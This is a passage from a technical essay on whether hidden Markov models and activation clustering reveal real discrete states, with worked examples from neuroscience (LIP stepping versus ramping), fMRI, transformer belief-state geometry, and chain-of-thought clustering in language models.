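The 1 comes from the noise, and the second term comes from the part of the rise that a fixed average cannot capture. Each added state shrinks the second term, so the likelihood keeps increasing. With 1,000 measurements, the second state increases the log-likelihood by about 550, the third by 235, the fourth by 118, the fifth by 66 and the sixth by 40.

Researchers often choose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which penalizes extra parameters:

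BIC = −2 ln L + p ln T

Here L is the likelihood, p is the number of parameters and T is the number of observations. The model with the lowest BIC wins. With K states, p is K² + K, because each state has a mean, a variance and K − 1 free transition probabilities. The sixth state adds 12 parameters, so it would have to raise the log-likelihood by at least 41. It falls just short, and the criterion stops at five states. With 10,000 measurements of the same rise, the sixth state's gain is ten times larger, but the required gain increases only to 55. The chosen number of states therefore grows with the amount of data:

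| Measurements | States chosen | Part of the rise covered by each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 0.6 |

These figures leave out the penalty for switching between states, but including it would not change any of the choices. With 1,000 measurements, each of the five states lasts about 200 steps, and they always follow one another in the same order. A researcher could easily take them for five stages of a process. A straight line with noise has only three parameters, and its BIC is about 500 points better than the five-state model's. A researcher who compares only models with different numbers of states will not discover this.

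### Too many states

Extra states can also make up for a model's flaws when the system does have states. Pohle and colleagues simulated an animal that switches between two behaviours, one with short movements and one with long movements, and keeps its current behaviour with probability 0.9 at each step. In each of seven variants, they changed one feature of the simulation but kept the two behaviours. They generated 100 recordings of 5,000 observations for each variant and fitted standard models with two to five states.

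They compared BIC with two other criteria. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a smaller penalty, 2p. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) resembles BIC but favours states whose observations overlap little. The table shows how often each criterion chose the correct number, two:

| Change to the simulation | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Outliers in 0.5 per cent of observations | 0% | 30% | 58% |
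| Long movements with an unusual distribution | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Switching that depends on the time of day | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Differences between individuals | 3% | 79% | 96% |
| One behaviour with a typical duration | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Switching that depends on the last two states | 0% | 2% | 92% |
| Averages that drift within each behaviour | 0% | 5% | 100% |

Extra states often appear because one standard distribution cannot match the long movements. Two states can then share them, which improves the fit even though the animal has no third behaviour. The variant with drifting averages is the closest to the ramp. In that variant, BIC selected three states in 95 per cent of recordings, and AIC selected five, the largest number tested, in 72 per cent.

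ICL did best in these simulations, but it can miss real states that produce similar observations, such as an animal's resting and foraging. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any automatic criterion will work in every case, and they advise researchers to combine the criteria with model checks and knowledge of the subject. *Penalized estimation in high-dimensional hidden Markov models with state-specific graphical models* (2012) also warns that a misspecified model may not give the correct number of states. Its estimates remained accurate when the data were mildly contaminated but became inaccurate when the contamination had heavy tails.

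### Steps or ramps in the parietal cortex

Neuroscientists had a long dispute about whether neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the macaque parietal cortex, switch between states or change their activity gradually. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, decides which way they are moving overall, and reports its decision by looking at one of two targets. Averaged over many trials, an LIP neuron's firing rate ramps up before the monkey chooses one target and ramps down before it chooses the other. Many researchers interpret the ramp as a running total of the evidence.

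Averaging can also produce a ramp from sudden steps. Suppose a neuron fires at 15 spikes per second and then jumps to 40, and the jump is equally likely to come at any moment between 200 and 700 milliseconds. The average across trials rises in a straight line from 15 to 40 over that period. At 450 milliseconds the neuron has jumped in half of the trials, so the average is 27.5, a rate the neuron never has in any trial. Looking at single trials does not settle whether the rate jumped or ramped, because spikes are irregular and sparse. At 20 spikes per second, a 50-millisecond window contains one spike on average and often none.

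Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, therefore fitted two models to the spikes of single trials. In the ramping model, a hidden quantity x follows a random walk with a steady drift:

x(t+1) = x(t) + β + noise

The drift β depends on the strength and direction of the dots' motion. The firing rate follows x until x reaches an upper limit, then stays constant. In the stepping model, which is closely related to a three-state hidden Markov model, the neuron starts at a middle rate and jumps at most once, at a random time, to a higher or lower rate. Both models generate spikes randomly at the current rate.

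The team analysed 40 neurons whose activity differed strongly between the two choices and whose average activity ramped. It compared the models by the deviance information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes complexity. The stepping model scored better for 31 neurons. The evidence was strong by the usual standard for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6. The stepping model also better described how the variance between trials changed over time. The direction of the inferred step predicted the monkey's choice better than spike count did, although the team had not used the choices to fit the model.

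When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials by their inferred step times, the average showed a sharp step. They acknowledge that this does not rule out ramps. The fit places each step where spikes happen to become more or less frequent, so the alignment can make a ramp look abrupt. Averaging trials without aligning them can instead hide real steps.

### The objections

In a technical comment on the study, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) argued that steps do not fit other experiments. In one, monkeys could respond as soon as they had decided. In slow trials, firing left its neutral level earlier than it would have if the neurons had stepped at the moment of decision. In another, monkeys saw a series of shapes that each provided some evidence, and firing changed by a graded amount with each shape. Later shapes had at least as much effect as earlier ones, whereas they would have had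 less if many neurons had already made their only step.

They also objected to how the two models were compared. They estimated that the monkey based its decisions on roughly 70 to 310 milliseconds of motion, in trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. It could therefore have started weighing the evidence at different times in different trials. The stepping model let steps occur at random times, but the ramping model required every ramp to start at the same point in the trial, so a short ramp at an unpredictable time would fit the stepping model better.

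In a response published in 2016, Latimer and colleagues called these points irrelevant to their original finding that stepping described most of the spike trains better than the standard ramping model. This defends the statistical result but does not show that the neurons step, because a model can fit better than a poor alternative and still be wrong.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, identified a weakness in the ramping model, the rival to the stepping model. When the evidence points away from a neuron's preferred target, its firing rate typically falls and then levels off at about 10 spikes per second. The ramping model had an upper limit on the rate but no lower one, so a falling rate could only continue towards zero. If the model predicts 0.5 spikes per second for the last half second of a trial and five spikes occur, that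 count is about 28,000 times less likely than under a steady rate of 10. Fitting the model therefore favours a flatter ramp, which misses the early fall.

Zylberberg and Shadlen demonstrated the effect on simulated ramps. The comparison correctly favoured ramping in 31 of the 32 original datasets, but it strongly favoured stepping after they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same ramps. Real neurons showed a similar pattern. The comparison favoured ramping for 5 of the 9 neurons whose low rate was under 2 spikes per second, but for only 4 of the other 31. In data from the experiment with free response times, removing some spikes to lower the overall rate increased the number of neurons classified as ramping from 4 to 8.

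A slightly wrong spike distribution, a second signal mixed into the response, or parameters that change during the session can also make simulated data from one model look more like the other. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports a similar ambiguity in dopamine signals, with about half of the single trials fitted better by a ramp and half by a step. The study favours slow ramps based on other evidence.

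### A better ramp and more neurons

Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, improved both models. They first allowed for more realistic spike variability, and stepping still described more neurons than ramping. They then gave the ramping model a baseline firing rate above zero and an output that levels off as x increases, and it described roughly as many neurons as stepping did. Much of the earlier advantage of steps therefore depended on the shape of the ramp. The change also makes the two models harder to tell apart, because a steady rise in x can now produce a quick climb in firing followed by a plateau.

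Newer electrodes record many neurons at once, so researchers can follow a single decision without averaging over trials. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, 2024) used such recordings from LIP and found that the combined activity on single trials behaved like a drifting random walk. *Tracking the evolution of a single choice* (Talluri and Nienborg, 2024) describes this as further evidence that the brain makes decisions by gradual accumulation. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* compared LIP with the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps control eye movements. Average activity looked similar in both areas, apart from a burst in the colliculus before the eye movement, but the dynamics on single trials differed.

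These results are strong evidence for gradual change in the population but weaker evidence about individual neurons, because averaging over neurons that step at different times also produces a ramp. Latimer and colleagues had raised this possibility. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* explores it in a simulated circuit and notes that individual neurons can step while the population ramps. Conversely, a neuron that responds only above a certain value of a continuous decision variable would appear to step even though the variable rises smoothly. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in premotor cortex* proposes that neurons respond in different ways to one such variable.

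Recent work still treats LIP mainly as an accumulator. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) describes LIP population activity in these terms and studies how it changes when monkeys report separately that they have decided and what they have decided.

### Hidden Markov models of brain scans

Hidden Markov models are also common in fMRI, where researchers have tested whether their transition rules fit the data. *Modeling state-transition dynamics in brain signals by memoryless Gaussian mixtures* (Ezaki, Himeno and colleagues, 2020) compared hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, which are simpler. A Gaussian mixture also assigns each volume to one of several Gaussian distributions, but it ignores the order of the volumes. The team fitted both models, with two states each, to scans of 1,003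 people from the Human Connectome Project.

The hidden Markov model did not match the sequence of states it inferred from the scans. Its switching probabilities were 19 to 34 per cent higher than those counted in the sequence. Under the model, the shortest visits to a state should also be the most common, but the inferred visits clustered around a typical length. Part of this mismatch may come from the inference, since the most probable sequence tends to skip brief visits. Simulating data from the fitted model and inferring the states again would show how large this effect is.

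Ezaki and colleagues also tested both models on simulated data with known states. When the states followed a fixed pattern (1, 1, 2, 2 and so on), the hidden Markov model did no better than the mixture and sometimes worse. It also did worse when each state was chosen by a coin toss. On the real scans, the mixture gave more consistent state frequencies across a person's four sessions when the data had 5 to 25 dimensions, but the models differed little at 50. The hidden Markov model's states lasted about 20 volumes, so a 1,200-volume session contained only around 60 visits, and the state frequencies would vary more by chance. The mixture's greater consistency is therefore not strong evidence that it found truer states.

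The researchers set the number of states in both models to two, so the comparison cannot show whether the brain has states. Ezaki and colleagues recommend the mixture model as a simple first choice, but they do not claim that brain activity has no memory.

Ahrends, Stevner and colleagues (2022), in *Data and model considerations for estimating time-varying functional connectivity in fMRI*, studied a different failure, in which the model assigns an entire scanning session to one state. The states then describe differences between people instead of changes over time. To measure this, they averaged the share of each person's session taken up by its most common state, so a value of 1 means that nobody switched states.

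In simulated signals that contained both real switching and differences between people, the model missed the switching when it was subtle and the differences were large. A session in which the model finds no transitions is therefore not good evidence that the brain stayed in one state. In real scans of 200 people, the outcome depended on how the researchers had divided the brain into regions. Averaged over all runs, the most common state took up 36 per cent of a session with one division and 55 per cent with another.

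Models with few observations per parameter also tended to assign whole sessions to one state. Each state has its own table of covariances between regions, so the number of parameters grows quickly as regions are added. By the team's formula, a 12-state model has about 67 free parameters per state with 10 regions, 1,287 with 50 and 5,062 with 100.

Two state methods can disagree even on the same recordings. For *Microstates and power envelope hidden Markov modeling probe bursting brain activity at different timescales*, Coquelet, De Tiège and colleagues (2022) simultaneously recorded EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, in 42 adults. Earlier studies had reported similar durations for EEG microstates and the states of hidden Markov models, which suggested a common origin. In these recordings, the two kinds of state differed in location and timing.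 Coquelet and colleagues conclude that the methods detect different kinds of event. This is possible, but the result also shows that similar durations are weak evidence that two methods have found the same states.

### When the models work

Hidden Markov models can reliably find real states when their assumptions hold. In the unmodified simulation by Pohle and colleagues, BIC and ICL both selected two states in all 100 recordings. In speech recognition, researchers can also train the models on data whose states they know.

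The models can also predict well when the states are not real. Pohle and colleagues give the example of share prices. We can't reasonably assume that a market has a fixed number of states, but a model with a few states can still forecast the range of future returns well. For forecasting, they would accept the wrong number of states if the model fit better. Ahrends and colleagues similarly defend using states for fMRI because states are easier to interpret and to compare between groups, though they acknowledge that a single, more complex model can explain the data as well or better.

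### What a fair test needs

To support a claim that the states are real, researchers must compare the state model with a continuous model of similar flexibility. In the LIP dispute, adding a baseline rate and a saturating output to the ramp model removed most of the step model's advantage. If one model allows random timing or irregular spikes, the other should too. The comparison should also allow for mixed cases, such as a signal that drifts within each state.

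Scoring the models on held-out data protects against overfitting, but a five-state model would still predict new measurements of the same ramp better than a two-state model. Held-out data can only show which of the tested models predicts best, so the continuous model has to be among them. The discrete and continuous models also need the same preprocessing, because changing only the filter reversed the result in the simulated fMRI comparison described earlier.

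Researchers also need recovery tests, in which they simulate data from each model, fit both models to the simulated data, and count how often the comparison selects the correct one. The simulations have to resemble the real data. The original ramping model passed such a test because its simulated trials lacked the late spikes that real neurons produce.

*Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain* reports recovery tests for distinguishing steps from ramps in single neurons. At 20 spikes per second and 40 trials, close to the number available for a typical neuron in its dataset, the method identified the correct model 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Reaching 80 per cent took about 160 trials with idealized spikes and 320 with realistic variability. As the noise in the simulated ramps increased, the method still classified steps correctly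 but more often misclassified ramps as steps. It also could not reliably classify signals that were partly step and partly ramp. Combining neurons from the same session would help, but by the paper's estimate this takes about 120 neurons recorded together, and the largest group in its data had 91.

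## Transformers trained on a process whose states are known

Researchers can run a recovery test on a transformer by training it on sequences from a small hidden Markov process and then looking for the process's states in its activation vectors. The transformer receives only the tokens, not the process's current state, so it can represent at most the probability of each state.

### Belief states and their update

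A belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer who knows the process gives to its latent states after seeing the tokens so far. Much of this research uses the Mess3 process, which has three latent states and the tokens A, B and C. In one version, the source stays in its state with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits a token. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours B and state 3 favours C in the same way.

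Let η(i) be the present probability of state i, and let T(z)ᵢⱼ be the probability that a source in state i moves to state j and emits token z. Summing η(i)·T(z)ᵢⱼ over all i gives the probability that the source is now in j and has emitted z. Bayes' rule divides this by the total probability of z:

η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i)·T(z)ᵢⱼ / Σₖ Σᵢ η(i)·T(z)ᵢₖ

Before the first token, each state has probability 1/3. If that token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), because the states are equally likely beforehand and emit A with these probabilities. If the second token is B, the update runs as follows:

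| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 1 |
| After a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 1 |
| Multiplied by the chance of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.163 |
| Belief after AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 1 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted one nearer to that token's corner. The reachable beliefs therefore form a fractal made of three smaller copies of itself. In *Divergent Predictive States*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) explain that a hidden Markov process with finitely many latent states typically has infinitely many belief states, and they give an example with only two latent states.

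### Finding the beliefs in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small four-layer transformers on Mess3 and on a five-state process called RRXOR. In RRXOR, two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The context was ten tokens long, and each layer's activation vector a had 64 entries. For every possible input, the team calculated the correct belief b and used linear regression to find the W and c that best fit

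b ≈ W·a + c

For Mess3, the fitted points from the last layer closely reproduced the fractal. The fit improved gradually during training, so the transformer's design alone did not produce the pattern. The fit also held when the team fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, which rules out the possibility that a regression on 64 numbers could produce the fractal from any data.

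The Mess3 results cannot show whether the network represents beliefs or only next-token probabilities. The chance that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659·η(1), so the next-token probabilities form the same fractal as the beliefs on a smaller scale. RRXOR is a better test because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the fitted points matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The regression was fitted to the beliefs, which favours the first figure, but it could only succeed if the activations contained more than the next-token probabilities. The fit worked only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers. They did not test whether the network uses these beliefs to make its predictions.

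*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes how a one-layer transformer computes the beliefs. Attention adds a separate correction for each earlier token, and the correction shrinks by a constant factor with each token of distance (0.55 in one experiment). The sums form a fractal that differs from the belief fractal, and the rest of the layer then reshapes it to match. Clusters of activations taken between these two steps may therefore match neither the source's states nor the observer's beliefs.

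### Two partitions of the belief triangle

Suppose that a network's activations reproduce the Mess3 beliefs exactly, and that a researcher who does not know the source divides them into regions. One partition labels each belief by its most likely state, which gives three regions. Another uses a corner label only if a state has a probability of at least 0.9, and otherwise uses the label "undecided", which gives four. The table shows what happens to the label when the fourth token arrives, averaged over all 27 three-token contexts according to their probability:

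| | Keeps its label | Moves to each other state or corner | Becomes undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's own states | 0.90 | 0.05 | – |
| Three regions | 0.84 | 0.08 | – |
| Four regions, from a corner | 0.76 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Four regions, from undecided | 0.46 | 0.18 | – |

Neither partition recovers the source's transition matrix. With three regions, the label changes at 16 per cent of steps, while the source changes state at 10 per cent. With four regions, the label never goes directly from one corner to another. This rule holds for sequences of any length, because a single token can raise a state's probability from 0.1 to at most 0.64. A researcher might call "undecided" a transitional state, but the source always moves directly between its three states, and "undecided" means that an observer needs more evidence to tell which one it is in.

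The next three-region label also depends on earlier tokens, not only on the current label and the next token. A single B after A makes state 2 the most likely, but a B after AA leaves state 1 ahead, by 0.54 to 0.42. The contexts AB and BB both get the label for state 2, but the next token is B with probability 0.50 after AB and 0.76 after BB. By the behavioural definition that Kolen used for automata, AB and BB are different states because they lead to different futures.

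### When finitely many beliefs are enough

Clustering is more likely to work if the source is unifilar, meaning that its present state and the token it emits determine its next state. Once an observer is certain of the state, they remain certain after every later token. Mess3 is not unifilar, because a source that emits A from state 1 may stay in state 1 or move to another state.

Shai and colleagues give a simple unifilar example that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer starts with equal probabilities for the three positions in this cycle. After 00, the next token must be 1, because only a random 0 followed by the fixed 0 can produce that pair. The observer can reach seven belief states in total. Four are temporary, because the observer is certain of the position after at most three tokens. The other three follow one another exactly as the source's states do.

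A network trained on this process could have well-separated clusters with the correct transitions if its activations reflect the beliefs. A researcher who included the first few tokens would find up to seven clusters for a source with three states. For RRXOR, clustering any single layer would also have missed beliefs that were spread over several layers.

Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, studied the effect of dividing the space of beliefs into small cubes. If prediction requires finitely many states, a fine enough grid separates them all and so keeps everything that matters for prediction, much as a generating partition keeps everything about a chaotic trajectory. No grid is fine enough when prediction requires infinitely many states. The number of states the data can support then grows with the length of the recording, as it did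 when hidden Markov models divided up a ramp. In one of their examples, it grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of observations.

*Computational Mechanics* proves that any partition of past sequences that predicts as well as possible must refine the causal states, which group together pasts that give the same probabilities for the whole future. A researcher can therefore split a causal state without losing predictive power, but merging two causal states loses some.

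### Several processes at once, and language models

Real text depends on many hidden variables. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes transformers trained on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. Tracking all combinations of their states jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. Eleven dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance in the trained network's activations, and the parts of the activations representing different processes were nearly at right angles. Clustering the whole activation vector would mix the five processes, so a change of cluster might reflect a change in any of them.

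*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to two processes that influence each other. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about each process with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the part of the activation vector for one process with the belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original prediction and the one that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. This shows that the network uses these beliefs, although the intervention did not work well for every process they tried. They also found that merging symbols in the sequence can destroy the separation between the two processes and make the network use more dimensions.

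Language models can also form such beliefs without training on the process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six open-weight models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. Beliefs fitted from the activations reached a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a Markov chain that uses the last three to five letters, so a short memory could explain its accuracy. Replacing the fitted belief with an unrelated one made predictions much worse, which is stronger evidence that the models use beliefs.

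*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested a setting closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote text while a hidden variable with eight states pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The states formed a ring, and the variable could move only to a neighbouring state. A small transformer trained on the text represented the beliefs about this variable with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a transformer trained on text written with a variable that could jump to any state.

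When Jerpelea averaged the small transformer's activations for each state, the eight averages formed a ring in the correct order. Short-term memory could have produced this apparent map of the transition rules. Just after a switch, the activations still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so each average moves towards its neighbours' averages. The visible ring disappeared when Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch. A more sensitive test still found some ring structure, and the correct order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 orders. The same problem could affect any study that averages activations by label and then compares the distances between averages with a transition matrix.

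In ordinary text, nobody knows the true latent states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might form belief triangles. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to describe each activation vector with a few active components, and a feature is a direction it finds in activation space. Levinson warns of "tiling artifacts", in which features that cover different stretches of one variable look like the corners of a triangle. To rule them out, he checked whether a position in the triangle predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one of two tests, and none of three random groups did. The check assumes that when features merely tile a variable, one feature captures the whole signal. If each feature covers only a short stretch, a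 combination could predict better even without a belief triangle.

### Counting along a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case of tiling in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave the model text with a fixed line width. To predict where a line ends, the model needs the number of characters since the last line break, which is not explicit in the tokens.

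They found ten features that respond to this count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. They also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them, so ten features can approximate all 150 points.

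The features become active in a fixed order because a line can only get longer until it ends. For a simplified example, suppose each feature covers exactly 15 characters, every token adds four characters, and a researcher labels each token by its active feature. The label then repeats about 73 per cent of the time and otherwise changes to the next one. It never skips ahead, and it goes back only at a line break, when the character count returns to zero. The transition matrix looks like that of a process with ten stages and strict rules.

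These rules describe how characters accumulate in the text. With lines of 60 characters, only the first four labels appear, and the fourth leads back to the first. With lines of 150 characters, the cycle has ten labels. The transition rules change with line length, although the network and its features stay the same.

Gurnee and colleagues found that feature dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, so the features are not arbitrary bins. They call this division canonical "in some sense", but a continuum can also have a repeatable division, as the anxiety questionnaires showed. They also tested whether the model uses the count. Removing the six dimensions from the activations mainly harmed line-break prediction, and inserting the average activation for a different count changed where the model broke the line. These tests show that the count affects the output,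 but they are not evidence for ten states over a curve.

The model does make one discrete choice, whether to continue the line or break it. This choice depends on whether the next word fits on the line, so no fixed cut on the character count would reproduce it. A flat boundary separates the two cases well in a combined space of remaining characters and next-word length.

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in open-weight models, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia. They report that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

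Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. They consider the discrete description true but needlessly complicated, and call the extra effort of understanding it a "complexity tax". For example, comparing the count with the line width involves many separate interactions in terms of features, but can be described as a single rotation that lines one curve up with another. They still defend features as a way to discover what to look for. Their first attempt, without features, made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Using features, they found the count, and could then describe the curve because they knew which variable ran along it. They expect finding such a variable to be much harder for concepts with no obvious numerical scale.

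## Clustered reasoning steps in language models

In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues cluster a quantity that can only rise over a whole written answer, as the character count does within a line. They interpret the order of the clusters as phases of a model's reasoning.

### From written steps to a Markov chain

The team used three open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and six sets of questions. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, HotpotQA and MuSiQue require facts from several texts, and CSQA and SocialIQA test common sense. A prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the team processed each answer as follows:

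1. Split the answer into steps at markers such as "Step 1:".
2. Take each token's activation vector from the last layer and project it to 128 numbers.
3. Arrange the vectors of step t in a matrix X(t), with one row per token, and compute the Gram matrix X(t)ᵀX(t). Each of its entries multiplies two of the 128 numbers and adds up the products over the step's tokens.
4. Add this matrix to a running total, G(t) = G(t−1) + X(t)ᵀX(t).
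5. Describe the step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of G(t), in order of size. Each eigenvalue measures how far the vectors so far extend in one direction.
6. Cluster the steps into five states with k-means and count the transitions between them.

The team also wrote a short description of each cluster. The transition matrices were asymmetric, with some clusters mostly starting answers and others absorbing transitions at the end. Yu and colleagues conclude that the transition structure "reflects meaningful reasoning phases, rather than arbitrary or noisy transitions". Their evidence is that the clusters look well separated in plots, that the clusters' roles match their average positions in the answers, and that similar patterns appear across datasets.

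### What a running total guarantees

A Gram matrix is positive semidefinite, which means that for any list v of 128 numbers

vᵀX(t)ᵀX(t)v = |X(t)v|² ≥ 0

The k-th largest eigenvalue of G is the highest level that vᵀGv can be kept at or above for every v of length 1 in some k-dimensional space. Adding a positive semidefinite matrix cannot lower vᵀGv for any v, so it cannot lower that level either. This is a case of Weyl's inequality:

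λₖ(G(t)) ≥ λₖ(G(t−1)) for every k

None of the 64 coordinates can therefore shrink as an answer gets longer. The 128 eigenvalues add up to the total squared length of all the token vectors so far, and the largest 64 make up at least half of that sum. If the vectors have similar lengths, the coordinates mainly measure how much text the model has written.

Suppose an answer consists of 20 identical steps. After t steps, every eigenvalue is t times its value after the first step, so the steps lie at equal distances along a straight line. The best division into five clusters is five blocks of four:

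| State | Steps | Average position | Stays | Advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 6.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9–12 | 10.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 13–16 | 14.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 17–20 | 18.5 | 1 | 0 |

The chain never goes back, and its last state is absorbing, so the chain cannot leave it. A researcher could give the states names such as "setup" and "analysis", although the model did the same thing 20 times. Variation between steps hardly weakens the pattern. If each step adds a random amount between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average, the total after ten steps typically differs from its expected value by only about 0.9 of an average step.

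The same transition rules appear whenever a researcher bins a quantity that accumulates, such as a car's mileage or the number of words in a draft. A quantity that trends upward with noise produces similar rules, except that it occasionally falls back into the previous bin when it is near a boundary.

### When the order can reverse

An answer can return to an earlier cluster even if its coordinates never decrease. Suppose two clusters have centres at (14, 6) and (16, 4). An answer that passes through (14, 5), (16, 5) and (16, 7) starts in the first cluster, moves to the second and then returns to the first. This can happen because the second centre is higher than the first in one coordinate and lower in the other.

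If one centre is at least as high as another in every coordinate, an answer that has moved closer to the higher centre can never become closer to the lower one again. K-means in effect decides which of the two is closer by comparing a weighted sum of the coordinates with a fixed threshold. None of the weights is negative in this case, so the sum cannot fall.

The order is also nearly strict when one eigenvalue accounts for most of the distance between steps. If each identical step added 100, 10 and 1 to the three largest eigenvalues, the largest would contribute about 99 per cent of the squared distance. Yu and colleagues do not report the sizes of the eigenvalues, so a strict one-way order in their data is likely but not certain.

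This argument follows from the published equations. It would fail if the team had divided each running total by the number of tokens so far, because the coordinates could then decrease. Multiplying each coordinate by its own fixed factor would not affect the argument, because they would all still only grow. The paper's appendix describes the projection to 128 numbers but does not mention dividing by the token count, and the paper does not link to any code. *How Hard Does It Think?*, which shares four authors with it, describes the same procedure in more detail, with seven clusters, and does not mention any normalization.

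Dividing by the number of tokens would still leave some signs of position. A first step of 30 tokens can produce at most 30 nonzero eigenvalues, so the other 34 coordinates are zero until the model writes more. A running average also changes less with each new step, so labels late in an answer would tend to persist.

### The match with step position

Yu and colleagues also used the transition matrix to simulate ten-step sequences. They compared each cluster's average position in these sequences with its average position in real answers. The two rankings of the five clusters were identical for seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, and had a correlation of 0.7 for the other two.

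Agreement is expected here because the simulations use transition probabilities counted from the same answers. It does not show that the Markov chain is right. In the 20-step example, the real answers always reach the last state at step 17. The chain also first reaches it at step 17 on average, but with a standard deviation of about 7 steps. The p-value of 0.001 reported for perfect agreement is also too small. Five clusters have 120 possible orders, so two random rankings would match with a probability of 0.008.

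According to the table's caption, the simulated positions come first, but the order is probably reversed. One cluster's second figure is between 6.35 and 6.56 in all nine rows. Ten-step simulations that entered an absorbing state at step 3 and stayed there would give 6.5, whereas the sample answer in the appendix has only four steps.

If the first figures are the real ones, Llama's clusters on SocialIQA have average positions of 1.16, 1.99, 2.98, 3.59 and 3.88, so the first three are close to the step numbers. The match is weaker for Gemma on GSM8K, where four of the five averages lie between 2.68 and 3.02. The amount of text could also explain the clusters, because two steps of 60 tokens give about the same total as four steps of 30. The clusters could also differ in content, and average positions cannot distinguish these explanations.

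### Whether the clusters describe roles

Reasoning steps can still have roles. A first step often restates the problem, and a last step usually gives the answer. Because a step's role is correlated with its position, clusters based only on position would also contain steps with similar roles, and a person could give those clusters sensible descriptions.

The descriptions may therefore contain real information, but the evidence that clustering found the roles is weak. In the appendix's example, each step's text begins with its number, so whoever wrote the descriptions could probably see the step's position. The names also do not fit the positions well. On SocialIQA, the paper ranks "answer synthesis" third of five, "scenario description" fourth and "detailed option evaluation" fifth, but it describes the typical path as scenario description, then option evaluation, then answer synthesis. The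 short explanations beside the names fit the ranking better. For example, the fifth cluster's explanation is about integrating the steps into a conclusion.

In a better test, people would label individual steps without seeing the step numbers or clusters. If the clusters predicted these labels better than step number and the amount of text so far did, they would contain information about the steps' roles beyond what position provides.

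*How Hard Does It Think?* uses the clusters to interpret another measure, reasoning energy, which adds up how much the similarities between a step's tokens change from one layer to the next. This measure restarts at each step, so the running total cannot explain why energy varies within an answer. The paper attributes the variation to semantic states, an explanation that depends on the clusters. Plotting energy against step number would show whether the clusters explain anything that step number does not.

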